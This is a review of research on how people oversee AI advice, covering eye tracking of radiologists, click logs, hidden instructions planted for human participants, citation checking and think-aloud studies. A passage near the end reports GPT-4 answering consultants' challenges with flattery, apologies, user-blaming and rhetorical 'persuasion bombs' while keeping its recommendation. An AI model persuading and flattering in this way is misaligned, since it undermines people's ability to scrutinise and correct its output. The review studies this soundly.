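The X-ray card was less prone to this problem because it named a body region where fluid shows up, which is worth checking whether or not the AI is right. The red box marked the spot that had supposedly led to the AI's verdict, so an error in the explanation also led people to search in the wrong place.

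### What radiologists do when the AI marks nothing

When an AI system misses a cancer, it leaves no mark or explanation to inspect. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects specialists in the UK's breast screening programme. Ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience examined 60 mammograms, first without AI and again at least six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The system missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set.

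For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their fixation rate changed far less, from 0.47 per second without AI to 0.44 with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks, and over that time the difference is less than one fixation. A supervisor who only counted fixations could easily miss it. The counts also don't show whether readers failed to look at the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it.

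The readers also made slightly shorter fixations with AI, 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56 without it. The researchers' abstract reports this result for healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, while AuntMinnie's article on the later full paper reports it for the missed cancers. The difference is too small to conclude much from in either case.

False marks did less harm. When the AI marked healthy tissue, the share of these cases that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Each mark came with a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it without AI, and two did with the marks on the screen.

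Everyone read the cases without AI first. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, and the system missed 35% of the cancers in this set. The results therefore show what can happen when the AI misses a cancer, but not how often readers would face such a case at work.

Correct marks can widen the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice, first with boxes that they believed came from an AI system and later without them. When a box was in the right place, the radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but they read for 4.9 seconds longer and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this with a mammography experiment by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance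 and Visual Search*, in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on lesions, covered less of the breast and were more accurate.

The three radiologists in Matsumoto's experiment differed widely, which the averages don't show. When the AI's boxes were correct, two of them took a median of 13 to 15 seconds per X-ray and looked at 74% to 86% of the lungs. The third took about five seconds and looked at 53%. This radiologist agreed with the AI on 95% of all cases. When the AI missed a lesion and marked nothing, the third radiologist got two of 12 cases right, compared with eight of the same 12 without AI. When the AI marked a healthy lung, the same radiologist again got two of 12 right, compared with seven without AI. The other two did slightly better with AI on the missed lesions and slightly worse on the false marks.

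One fast reader isn't enough to establish a general rule, particularly since this radiologist also read quickly without AI. The gaze figures come only from cases where the box was right, so they don't show where the radiologist looked when it was wrong.

### Can gaze predict who will rely on bad advice?

If people who follow bad advice look at the screen differently, software could in principle track an overseer's eyes and warn them. Cao and Huang (2022) explored this idea in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*. They analysed data from 35 people who looked at pictures of coloured blocks and worked out how each structure would look from above or below. Partway through each puzzle, an AI suggestion appeared. Depending on the group, the suggestions were perfect, slightly wrong in four of the ten puzzles, or badly wrong in all ten.

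People who spent a larger share of their gaze on the suggestion tended to give answers closer to it. Cao and Huang call this correlation strong in their abstract, but it was only 0.19, so gaze accounted for about 4% of the variation in agreement. Gaze share correlated somewhat more with how much people felt they had relied on the AI, at 0.30 for the easier puzzles and 0.37 for the harder ones. These calculations also treat each person's puzzles as separate observations, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

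The three groups also did not differ reliably in the share of their gaze that went to the AI's suggestion, although they agreed with the perfect AI on 98% of the squares in the answer grid and with the worst one on 55%. People may look at a suggestion to copy it or because something about it seems wrong. The intensive care doctors, for example, looked more at the unsafe doses and then stopped most of them. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong link between how many fixations a doctor made and how much the AI changed the doctor's dose. Blink rate, which tends to fall when people concentrate, did not predict the AI's influence either.

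Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, also measured pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. They had 54 people judge 12 factual claims with supporting evidence on the screen, four without AI, four with correct advice and four with wrong advice. Participants made more fixations on the claim and evidence when the advice was wrong than when it was correct. Wrong advice did not reliably change their accuracy, which was 82%, compared with 77% with correct advice and 78% without AI. But both kinds of advice made them more confident than they were without AI.

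Sun and colleagues then trained several models to predict from gaze and pupil size whether a person's decision would be correct, and tested them on people whose data the models had not seen. Most models were right about 79% of the time. Participants also made the right decision about 79% of the time, so a model that ignored the eye data and always predicted a correct decision would have done just as well. The researchers nevertheless conclude that eye tracking can predict accuracy relatively reliably.

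A better test is how well a model separates right decisions from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen right decision a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With eye data alone, the models did at best slightly better than guessing. They scored between 0.49 and 0.62 across all trials, and between 0.46 and 0.61 on trials where the advice was wrong, so that every wrong decision was a case of overreliance.

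Sun and colleagues found that the link between gaze and people's decisions changed with the quality of the advice, and they recommend that models account for whether the advice is correct. Researchers can do this in an experiment because they plant the errors themselves. At work, a designer who could already tell when the advice was wrong would not need to track the overseer's eyes to detect errors.

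## Clicks, reading times and hidden instructions: who opens an explanation and who reads it

Every eye-tracking experiment described above had fewer than 60 participants, whereas records of clicks and reading times often cover hundreds or thousands. These larger records show that people often leave explanations unopened or unread, but they don't show why. Someone may expect to learn nothing from an explanation, find it too much effort, or prefer not to know what it would reveal, and the log would look the same in each case. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have to change what the explanation could reveal, how much effort it takes, or what the person stands to gain from the decision.

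### An instruction that 87% of people missed

Spillner and colleagues, in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with the stated aim of directing extra help to those who needed it. They analysed data from 283 participants, who each judged 15 students. For each student, participants saw a table of details such as grades, family background and debt, made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion, and then made a final choice. The suggestion was correct for 11 of the 15 students. One group saw only the suggestion, while the other three also saw which details had counted most towards it, shown as coloured highlights in the table, a bar chart or a written text.

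In the chart and text groups, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations. It told participants to choose the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of those tested, 87% missed it (apparently 119 of 137 people). All of them had passed an ordinary attention check in the final questionnaire, so they had not just clicked through the whole study.

People also decided quickly. The paper reports that they spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. In that time they could glance at some highlights or read a sentence or two, and they also had to read the suggestion and click on an answer. However, the figure appears to include the group that had no explanation, since it fits the median of 5.9 seconds for all final decisions. The share was probably lower among people who had an explanation.

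Two findings changed the researchers' initial conclusion that almost nobody had taken the task seriously. One was that the hidden instruction came in the easiest of the 15 cases. Everyone tested had already chosen the right answer, and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. The 87% therefore describes people whose opinion the AI had just confirmed. It doesn't measure how many would have missed the instruction if the AI had contradicted them.

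Quick deciders were also no less accurate. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, against 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. But this is weak evidence that the quick deciders had used the explanations. The AI was right 73% of the time, so a person who accepted every suggestion without reading the explanation would have been right about as often. Participants improved from 65.5% on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones, and the suggestions alone could account for that. Easy cases probably also led to quick, correct answers.

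### When there seems to be nothing to learn

Spillner and colleagues estimated that participants took 54% as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Compared with no explanation, highlights made the final choice take 1.9 times as long, bar charts 3.2 times and texts 4.0 times. The researchers think much of this difference reflects how long each format takes to read, so the longer times don't show that people considered the texts more carefully.

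Reading less after agreement is reasonable up to a point, because two judges who agree are more likely to be right than either one alone. But they can still both be wrong. In this experiment, people's first choices were wrong in 34.5% of cases and the AI was wrong in about 27%. If those errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 9% of cases:

both wrong = 0.345 × 0.27 ≈ 0.09

both right = 0.655 × 0.73 ≈ 0.48

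share of agreed answers that are wrong = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.48) ≈ 0.16

About one in six of the answers on which the person and the AI agreed would then be wrong. The real share was probably higher, since both worked from the same table and were likely misled by the same cases. Yet when the AI agreed with them, participants changed their answer only 0.68% of the time. An overseer who reads explanations only after a disagreement will miss nearly all the errors they share with the AI, including any shared bias about which students drop out.

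People describe a similar rule for chatbots. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they decided whether to check an answer by how much harm an error could do. Some skipped the check for simple facts or matters that didn't affect them. Others think somebody has already checked. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels that would show how confident the AI was. One took a high-confidence label to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Such a label can only show the system's own estimate, so this user would skip the check even though nobody had verified the answer.

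### Texts that persuade whether or not the AI is right

When the AI disagreed with their first choice, the people judging the students switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched in 48% of cases when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent. These figures pool all four groups, including the one without explanations, and the difference may have come from the student data rather than the explanations.

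Written explanations made people much more likely to switch. The paper describes people with a text as 6.5 times as likely to switch as people with no explanation, but 6.5 is a ratio of odds, and the increase in probability is much smaller. The odds of switching are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. Suppose that 40% of people switch without an explanation:

odds without a text = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67

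odds with a text = 0.67 × 6.5 ≈ 4.3

chance of switching with a text = 4.3 / (1 + 4.3) ≈ 0.81

An odds ratio of 6.5 would roughly double the chance of switching, from 40% to 81%. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0 to 21.7, which would raise the same 40% to between 57% and 94%. It also applies only to people without prior experience of AI. For people with experience, the model's figures imply an odds ratio of about 1.8, which would raise the chance from 40% to only 55%.

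Among participants without AI experience, those who read or at least saw a text switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the texts were of little use for spotting errors. Participants with AI experience did better with texts, switching in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. With bar charts, however, they followed wrong suggestions slightly more often than right ones (59.0% compared with 53.0%). The researchers did not test these subgroup differences statistically, and some of the groups must have been small.

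### Wanting the prediction but not the reason

People who lack time or interest might skip both the AI's answer and its explanation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested whether people also avoid explanations on purpose. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, and their answers could determine what happened to real $10,000 loans. Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers. An AI system had rated one low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat the two equally.

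Some participants earned a fixed bonus of $0.50. Others earned $1.00 if the loan was repaid, so they, like the lender, gained from repayment. This second group might not welcome an explanation, because if it showed that the AI had marked a borrower down for race or gender, they would have to choose between their bonus and treating the borrowers fairly.

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, roughly 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. The two shares come from partly different groups of participants. Chan's (2025) registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, called for 2,500 participants. About three-quarters would choose only whether to see the explanation, and the other quarter would first choose whether to see the prediction.

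Participants whose bonus depended on repayment asked for the prediction more often than those with a fixed bonus, but they also declined the explanation more often. In a version that drew attention to checking the AI for unfairness, the difference in how often the two groups declined was about 10 percentage points. *Preference for explainable AI*, the online research library Altiorem's summary of the 2026 paper, puts the gap at 8.8 points.

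To find out what these participants were avoiding, Chan varied what the explanation could reveal. The gap almost vanished when the borrowers' race and gender were replaced with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. Effort can't easily account for this pattern, because the explanation should have taken about as much work to read in each version. These participants also didn't seem to expect that they would learn nothing, since they had most reason to avoid the explanation when it was most likely to tell them something.

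Learning that race and gender had contributed to the high risk rating made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards equal treatment. Altiorem also gives this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. A lender that wanted to maximise repayment would have a reason to leave explanations optional.

Deliberate avoidance for money accounts for only some of the unread explanations. More than half of the participants declined the explanation, but the difference between the two pay groups was only nine or ten points. Many people with a fixed bonus also declined it, although they had no money to lose by reading it. Some may not have cared or bothered, and others may have found the subject uncomfortable. The stakes were also small, at a dollar per person. A bank employee might gain much more by not reading an explanation, but might also face an inquiry. Participants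 who could cut another loan officer's bonus imposed penalties 51% higher on those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered.

### Bidding less for a more useful explanation

People can also fail to see that an explanation would help them. A second experiment in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) removed the conflict over fairness. Participants predicted whether a past loan applicant had repaid or defaulted, with a bonus at stake. An AI had labelled the applicant a high default risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation that named the main reason for the label. The computer drew a random price and sold the explanation at that price to anyone who had bid at least that much. Under this standard procedure, people do best by bidding exactly what the explanation is worth to them.

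Participants bid for the explanation twice, and between the bids they received a free private note about the applicant's two-year employment gap. The applicant had spent the time on an accredited training programme, but the AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job. After reading the note, participants bid 25.6% less, although they should have bid more.

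Suppose the AI's high-risk label is equally likely to rest on the employment gap or on something else, such as debt, and that 80% of applicants with that label default in either case. Before seeing the explanation, a participant should predict a default and will be right 80% of the time. Learning the AI's reason would not change that prediction, so the explanation has no practical value, although someone might still buy it out of curiosity.

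With the note, the reason matters. If the label rests on the gap, the AI has misread a harmless fact, and the applicant's real risk might be only 20%. If it rests on debt, the note is irrelevant and the risk is still 80%. A participant who has the note but not the explanation can't tell which case this is. The average risk is 50%, so any prediction is a coin toss. The explanation settles the question: predict repayment if it names the gap, and default if it names debt. Either prediction will be right 80% of the time. With a bonus of $1 for a correct prediction, the value of the explanation is:

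value = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) × bonus

before the note = (0.80 − 0.80) × $1 = $0

after the note = (0.80 − 0.50) × $1 = $0.30

These figures are invented, but the direction holds as long as the note makes the participant's best prediction depend on the AI's reason. Chan attributes the fall in bids to participants not thinking through what each possible explanation would imply. They may have felt that the note had already told them enough about the applicant.

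Other participants received a short tutorial that worked through the two cases, and they bid 23.7% more after the note. They bid in the same order, which helps rule out a loss of interest by the second bid. But the tutorial may have hinted that participants were supposed to value the explanation, so the rise could partly reflect a wish to give the expected answer.

In both the drop-out experiment and this one, people attached little value to an explanation, but the mistake is more serious here. Someone who skims the explanation for an easy case they have already got right loses nothing. But a loan officer who knows why an applicant was out of work may have information that the AI system lacks, and needs the explanation to tell whether that information matters.

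### Opening the sources behind an answer

Effort is a more likely reason for skipping the evidence when it is somewhere else, such as on a web page that a chatbot cites. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users, and most said they verified AI answers at least some of the time, often by inspecting sources. The people they interviewed valued sources highly but complained about the work of checking them.

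Logs show that people check much less than they report. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some answers came with one or five numbered citations, and hovering over a number showed a web address. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without telling them to look at the sources. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 people research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay on it. One group saw no sources, and the others saw sources in one of four layouts.

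| Experiment | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Pointing at a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Pointing at a source, or clicking on it | About 22% and 12% for the chatbot with the most checking |
| He and Liu | Clicking on a source | 0.32 to 0.85 clicks per person, depending on the layout |

Participants in the essay experiment sent the chatbot between four and five messages on average. They clicked on a source about once every 15 answers with one layout and once every five or six with another. Most never clicked on a source, although the researchers had told them to use credible and accurate information.

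Counting the people who point at a citation tends to overstate how many check it. A web address shows where a claim supposedly comes from, but not whether the page supports it, and the mouse may cross a citation by accident. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations pointed at at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw a single citation. People who see five citations have more to check, but they are also more likely to point at one by chance.

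He and Liu found no sign that putting sources in plain view led people to open more of them, as it should if effort were the main obstacle. When details of each source were always visible below the answer or beside it, people pointed at the sources 24 to 27 times on average, compared with four to five times when the details were hidden. The layout in which people first had to unfold a list got the most clicks, and the one in which a preview popped up under the mouse got the fewest, but these differences were small enough that chance could explain them. A title and a short extract may have satisfied people's curiosity, or clicking may have remained too much trouble with any layout, since each click still led to a whole web page to read.

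People open more sources when the interface doesn't give them an answer. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), participants tended to click on one source when using AI tools that answer questions with citations, but opened an average of four with a traditional search engine. The AI tools also displayed only about four sources on average, so there was less to open. Users of a traditional search engine mostly have to find the answer in the pages they open, while users who already have an answer open a source only to check it.

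These experiments don't show how much of the neglect comes from the effort of opening a source. People seem to have lost little or nothing by accepting a wrong answer, and some questions were about general knowledge, such as the students' question about why leaves change colour in the fall. Someone who already knew the answer would have had nothing to gain from a source, however easy it was to open. To isolate effort, researchers would need to vary how much work it takes to open a source while keeping the stakes and people's prior knowledge the same.

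### Trust in sources that nobody opens

Citations can raise trust even if people don't follow them. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people rated their trust in answers at 7.73 out of 10 on average without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones taken from other people's questions. The gain from random citations comes to only about 0.13 points (the benefit of having any citations minus the penalty for random ones). That is too small to rely on, though Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust.

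People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. It seems more likely from the records that doubt made them check than that checking made them doubt. If checking had caused the doubt, we might expect people who pointed at a random citation to trust the chatbot less in later questions, having just caught it citing an irrelevant page, but they did not. Ding and colleagues also favour this explanation.

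A much larger experiment found a similar effect on trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search answers to 4,927 US adults. Links to sources raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, which made no reliable difference to trust. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page, with most of the extra time on the first few questions. Even so, those whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust that answer less.

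The data can't confirm the natural explanation, which is that hardly anyone followed the bad links. Li and Aral counted all the clicks on a page, including those on the rating questions, so we don't know how often people opened a link. They also replaced only one link per answer, so a person could have opened a good link, found that it worked and reasonably trusted the rest.

Showing people more of an AI's reasoning can lead them to check other sources less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering. Some saw how uncertain the model was about its whole answer, some about individual words, and some about each step of its argument, shown in a diagram of claims for and against the conclusion.

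People with the diagram followed fewer links and made fewer searches than people who saw no information about uncertainty. They did not agree with the AI more often, but they were less confident in their own answers. The hospital planners similarly looked less at the shift plan and more at the explained advice. The diagram may have taken time away from reading the sources, or people may have thought its numbers were a good enough substitute for the sources. The language model itself produced those numbers, and it often assigns high confidence to wrong answers.

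## Think-aloud studies and observation at work: what people do with the reasons they read

Gaze and click records can show that someone opened an explanation, but not why that person believed or dismissed it. To find out, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while weighing an AI's predictions (*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance*). Half used census data to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography.

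Everyone first worked through 16 cases alone, then saw them again with predictions and explanations from an AI that was right on ten. For eight cases, the explanation showed how much each detail or word had counted towards the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

### Three kinds of intuition

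People drew on three kinds of intuition to override the AI. Some had a strong sense of the answer. One participant, who knew that truck drivers can earn good money for a hard job, said "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction". Others had views about which details matter and looked for weights that seemed wrong. The third kind concerned the AI's limits, such as bias or trouble with unusual cases.

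When participants felt sure of an answer and saw that the AI agreed, they decided quickly, sometimes without checking the explanation. Those who felt unsure read it more closely. If they found nothing wrong with it, or couldn't make sense of it, they tended to accept the prediction. Close reading therefore often meant that the reader lacked the knowledge to spot an error.

When the AI was wrong and the explanation showed weights, people gave up a correct answer in 18 of 31 cases. In eight of the 18, they said they were unsure of their own view. In six they found the explanation convincing, and in the other four they disagreed with it but followed the prediction anyway. A click log would not have captured these differences.

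With the similar cases, people gave up a correct answer only 14 times out of 38. They decided correctly about 71% of the time in both tasks, compared with 61% to 64% with the weights. The main reason seems to be that the similar cases sometimes exposed the AI's mistakes. When the AI's current prediction was wrong, people decided correctly 20 times out of 23 if it had also misjudged both similar cases, but only nine times out of 33 if it had judged both correctly.

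This warning sign was unusually dependable because the AI never misjudged both similar cases when its current prediction was right. With another system, the same sign might give false alarms. Participants also didn't recognise how much it helped them. Eleven of the 26 preferred the weights, although seven of those 11 had done better with the similar cases.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

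In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used a think-aloud study to find out what people look for in a chatbot's answer, then tested what they found in a larger experiment. In the first study, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions. When its first answer was right, they accepted it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they accepted it in 9 of 13, and they were about as confident in those answers as in the right ones (6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97).

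Participants said they relied on ChatGPT more when it explained more. Those who rejected a wrong answer had often noticed a contradiction or checked a source. One person accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until they learned from a source that ChatGPT had the board size wrong. Across the study, people reached a correct answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources. In another four cases, they checked sources and still accepted a wrong answer.

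In the experiment, the researchers gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with a prepared answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
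| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. An explanation alone raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but most of the drop for wrong answers disappeared when the sources came with an explanation.

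Whether to show the explanation as well as the sources depends on how often the AI is right:

share of correct decisions = (AI accuracy × right answers accepted) + (AI error rate × wrong answers rejected)

With these figures, showing both leads to more correct decisions than showing sources alone when the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. If people behaved as they did here and the AI were 90% accurate, they would decide correctly 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone. But they would also accept 77% of the AI's errors with both, compared with 68% with sources alone.

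Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions probably helped people reject wrong answers, but they occurred in only three questions, and the answers to those may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

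When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, even though the sources were real and relevant. People who saw sources but didn't click answered correctly 24.2% of the time. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may have helped less than the gap suggests.

Many participants treated a missing rationale as a warning. In their written comments, 28 people said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and 29 when it gave no sources. This was a poor rule in the experiment, because the researchers added explanations and sources equally often to right and wrong answers.

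### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating in intensive care

Medical advice often has several parts, and a doctor can accept some and reject others. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) recorded 24 intensive care clinicians thinking aloud as they chose treatments for four sepsis patients from real hospital records. The clinicians treated the first patient without AI. For the other three, a working AI model recommended doses of fluid and vasopressor. The recommendation came first as text alone, then with a chart of the patient data behind it, and finally with a chart comparing five possible treatments.

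| Response to the AI | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7 | Gave no sign that it influenced any decision |
| Negotiated | 12 | Took some parts of the advice and changed or delayed others |
| Considered | 3 | Followed a recommendation completely or not at all |
| Trusted | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

Among the clinicians who negotiated, one already agreed that a patient needed fluid and was happy to let the AI set the amount. Another wanted to give the fluid first and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the fluid didn't work. Logging either response only as "accepted" or "rejected" would be inaccurate.

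The clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time regardless of how it explained its advice, compared with 33% when they couldn't see its recommendation. But they rated the advice as more useful when it came with the chart of patient data. These comparisons are rough, because the clinicians made only 24 decisions with each version and all saw the versions in the same order.

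The recordings suggest one reason the explanations changed so little. A clinician rejected a recommendation because the chart didn't show why low blood urea nitrogen called for fluid instead of a vasopressor. The chart could not have shown this, because it explained only why the model had grouped the patient with certain others, not why the model recommended a particular treatment for that group. The clinician read the explanation carefully but rejected the advice for a reason unrelated to whether it was good.

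Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient, for instance with an ultrasound scan, to see whether more fluid would help. This would have been a better check than anything on the screen, but the experiment did not allow it. Nobody knew the best treatment for these patients, and the researchers had chosen cases where the AI departed from common practice, so the seven clinicians who ignored the AI may have been right.

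### Three radiology departments

At work, doctors can look at more evidence, but they have less time. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists at a US teaching hospital, beginning in 2019. The radiologists often explained their thinking aloud because they were also training students. In each of three departments, they formed their own view and then looked at the result from an AI tool, which gave no reasons. The tools' results differed from the radiologists' views in most of the cases observed.

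Only the lung cancer specialists regularly both questioned and used the AI tool's results. When the tool marked a spot they had missed, they followed the tissue through neighbouring images, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks in this way, accepted two and dismissed the third.

The breast cancer specialists usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it. Each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. Radiologists who estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays also rarely changed their minds. Their textbook gave one standard image per year of age, and they could not see how the tool arrived at results such as 11 years and 8 months. When they disagreed with the tool, they could only recheck the same X-ray and textbook.

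The radiologists could therefore scrutinize a result without any stated reason, provided they had rich images to check it against and thought the check was worth their time. The comparison can't show which of these conditions mattered more, because the departments differed in their tools, diseases and workloads. Nor can it show that the lung specialists made better decisions. The breast radiologists complained that their tool marked a lot of harmless tissue, and without long-term records of the patients' health, the researchers could not tell whether dismissing the marks was a mistake.

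An explanation might have helped in the bone-age department. Two radiologists there argued about whether the tool used the wrist bones, which some radiologists there considered a poor guide to age. The underlying software could produce a map of the areas of the image that most affected the estimate, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

### Asking the model to defend its answer

Unlike those radiologists, a chatbot user can ask for more reasons. In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, participants answered their three questions again, this time with suggested follow-up prompts such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, so the extra conversation reassured people more often than it changed their minds.

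*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article by Walsh from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's work. They had to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the model's replies by the kind of persuasion they contained.

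When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically repeated it with more statistics in its favour. Further questions brought apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, still with the same conclusion. If the consultants persisted, the replies mixed a wider range of appeals, which the researchers grouped under three headings from classical rhetoric:

- **Credibility:** displaying calculations, apologising for an error while calling it minor, or blaming the user for not supplying data.
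- **Logic:** citing precise-looking figures and recasting the comparison to support the original choice.
- **Emotion:** agreeing with the user, copying their wording and using "we" to suggest a partnership.

The study shows that a person can ask for reasons and receive advocacy instead. It is weaker evidence that the advocacy persuades people, since Walsh does not report how often consultants changed their minds. On his website, Downes notes that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, a model that stuck to its recommendation was not necessarily defending an error. The size of the study is also unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, possibly because it includes those who did not try to validate the output, which only 72 did.

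### What speech reveals and what it changes

Recording what people say can show what they think an explanation is. Nine of the 16 people in the ChatGPT think-aloud study took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers, often because they included citations or numbered steps. They could not have known this from the text. An overseer with the same belief might take a sensible explanation as proof that the system had worked sensibly, and gaze and click records would not reveal the mistake.

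But people may check sources more when they have to think aloud. Participants in that study opened sources in 63.8% of the cases where ChatGPT provided them, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. Thinking aloud was probably only part of the reason, because a researcher was also watching over a video call, and participants had often asked ChatGPT for the sources, so they were more likely to want to read them.

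This distortion makes one finding from Chen and colleagues more worrying. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with the weights than they had done without the AI, clearly for the biographies and less certainly for incomes. They were explaining their thinking to a researcher who prompted them whenever they fell silent, and people working without a researcher would probably read the weights less carefully.

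The samples are also small and unusual. Most of the 26 people in that study had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning, so the share who spotted a flaw is weak evidence of how other overseers would do. It is also hard to interpret what people leave out. Sivaraman and colleagues classed 21 decisions by seven clinicians as ignoring the AI because they found no sign of its influence in the recordings. In three of those decisions, the clinician never mentioned the recommendation and may have dismissed it or been swayed by it without saying so.

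## Decision experiments: when explanations raise acceptance and when they raise scrutiny

Most of the think-aloud studies had fewer than 30 participants, too few to measure how often an explanation changes a decision. Decision experiments use larger groups. Researchers show some people only the AI's advice and others the same advice with an explanation, then compare their decisions. The results can show whether the explanation helped people tell right advice from wrong, but not whether anyone read it.

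### A test for scrutiny

An explanation raises scrutiny if people reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. It raises mere acceptance if they accept more of both. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions, and people who see only its answers accept 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The table shows three ways an explanation could change these rates. The last two columns give the share of final decisions that are correct.

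| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions if the AI is right 80% of the time | Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 70% | 50% | 66% | 60% |
| Explanation raises scrutiny | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Explanation raises mere acceptance | 80% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Explanation raises general distrust | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

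Mere acceptance lets through twice as many of the AI's errors as scrutiny does, but if the AI is right 80% of the time, it leads to a slightly higher share of correct decisions (72% compared with 70%). A rise in accuracy may only mean that people agreed more often with an accurate AI, as in the experiments described earlier. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this problem about experiments in which the AI was more accurate than the participants.

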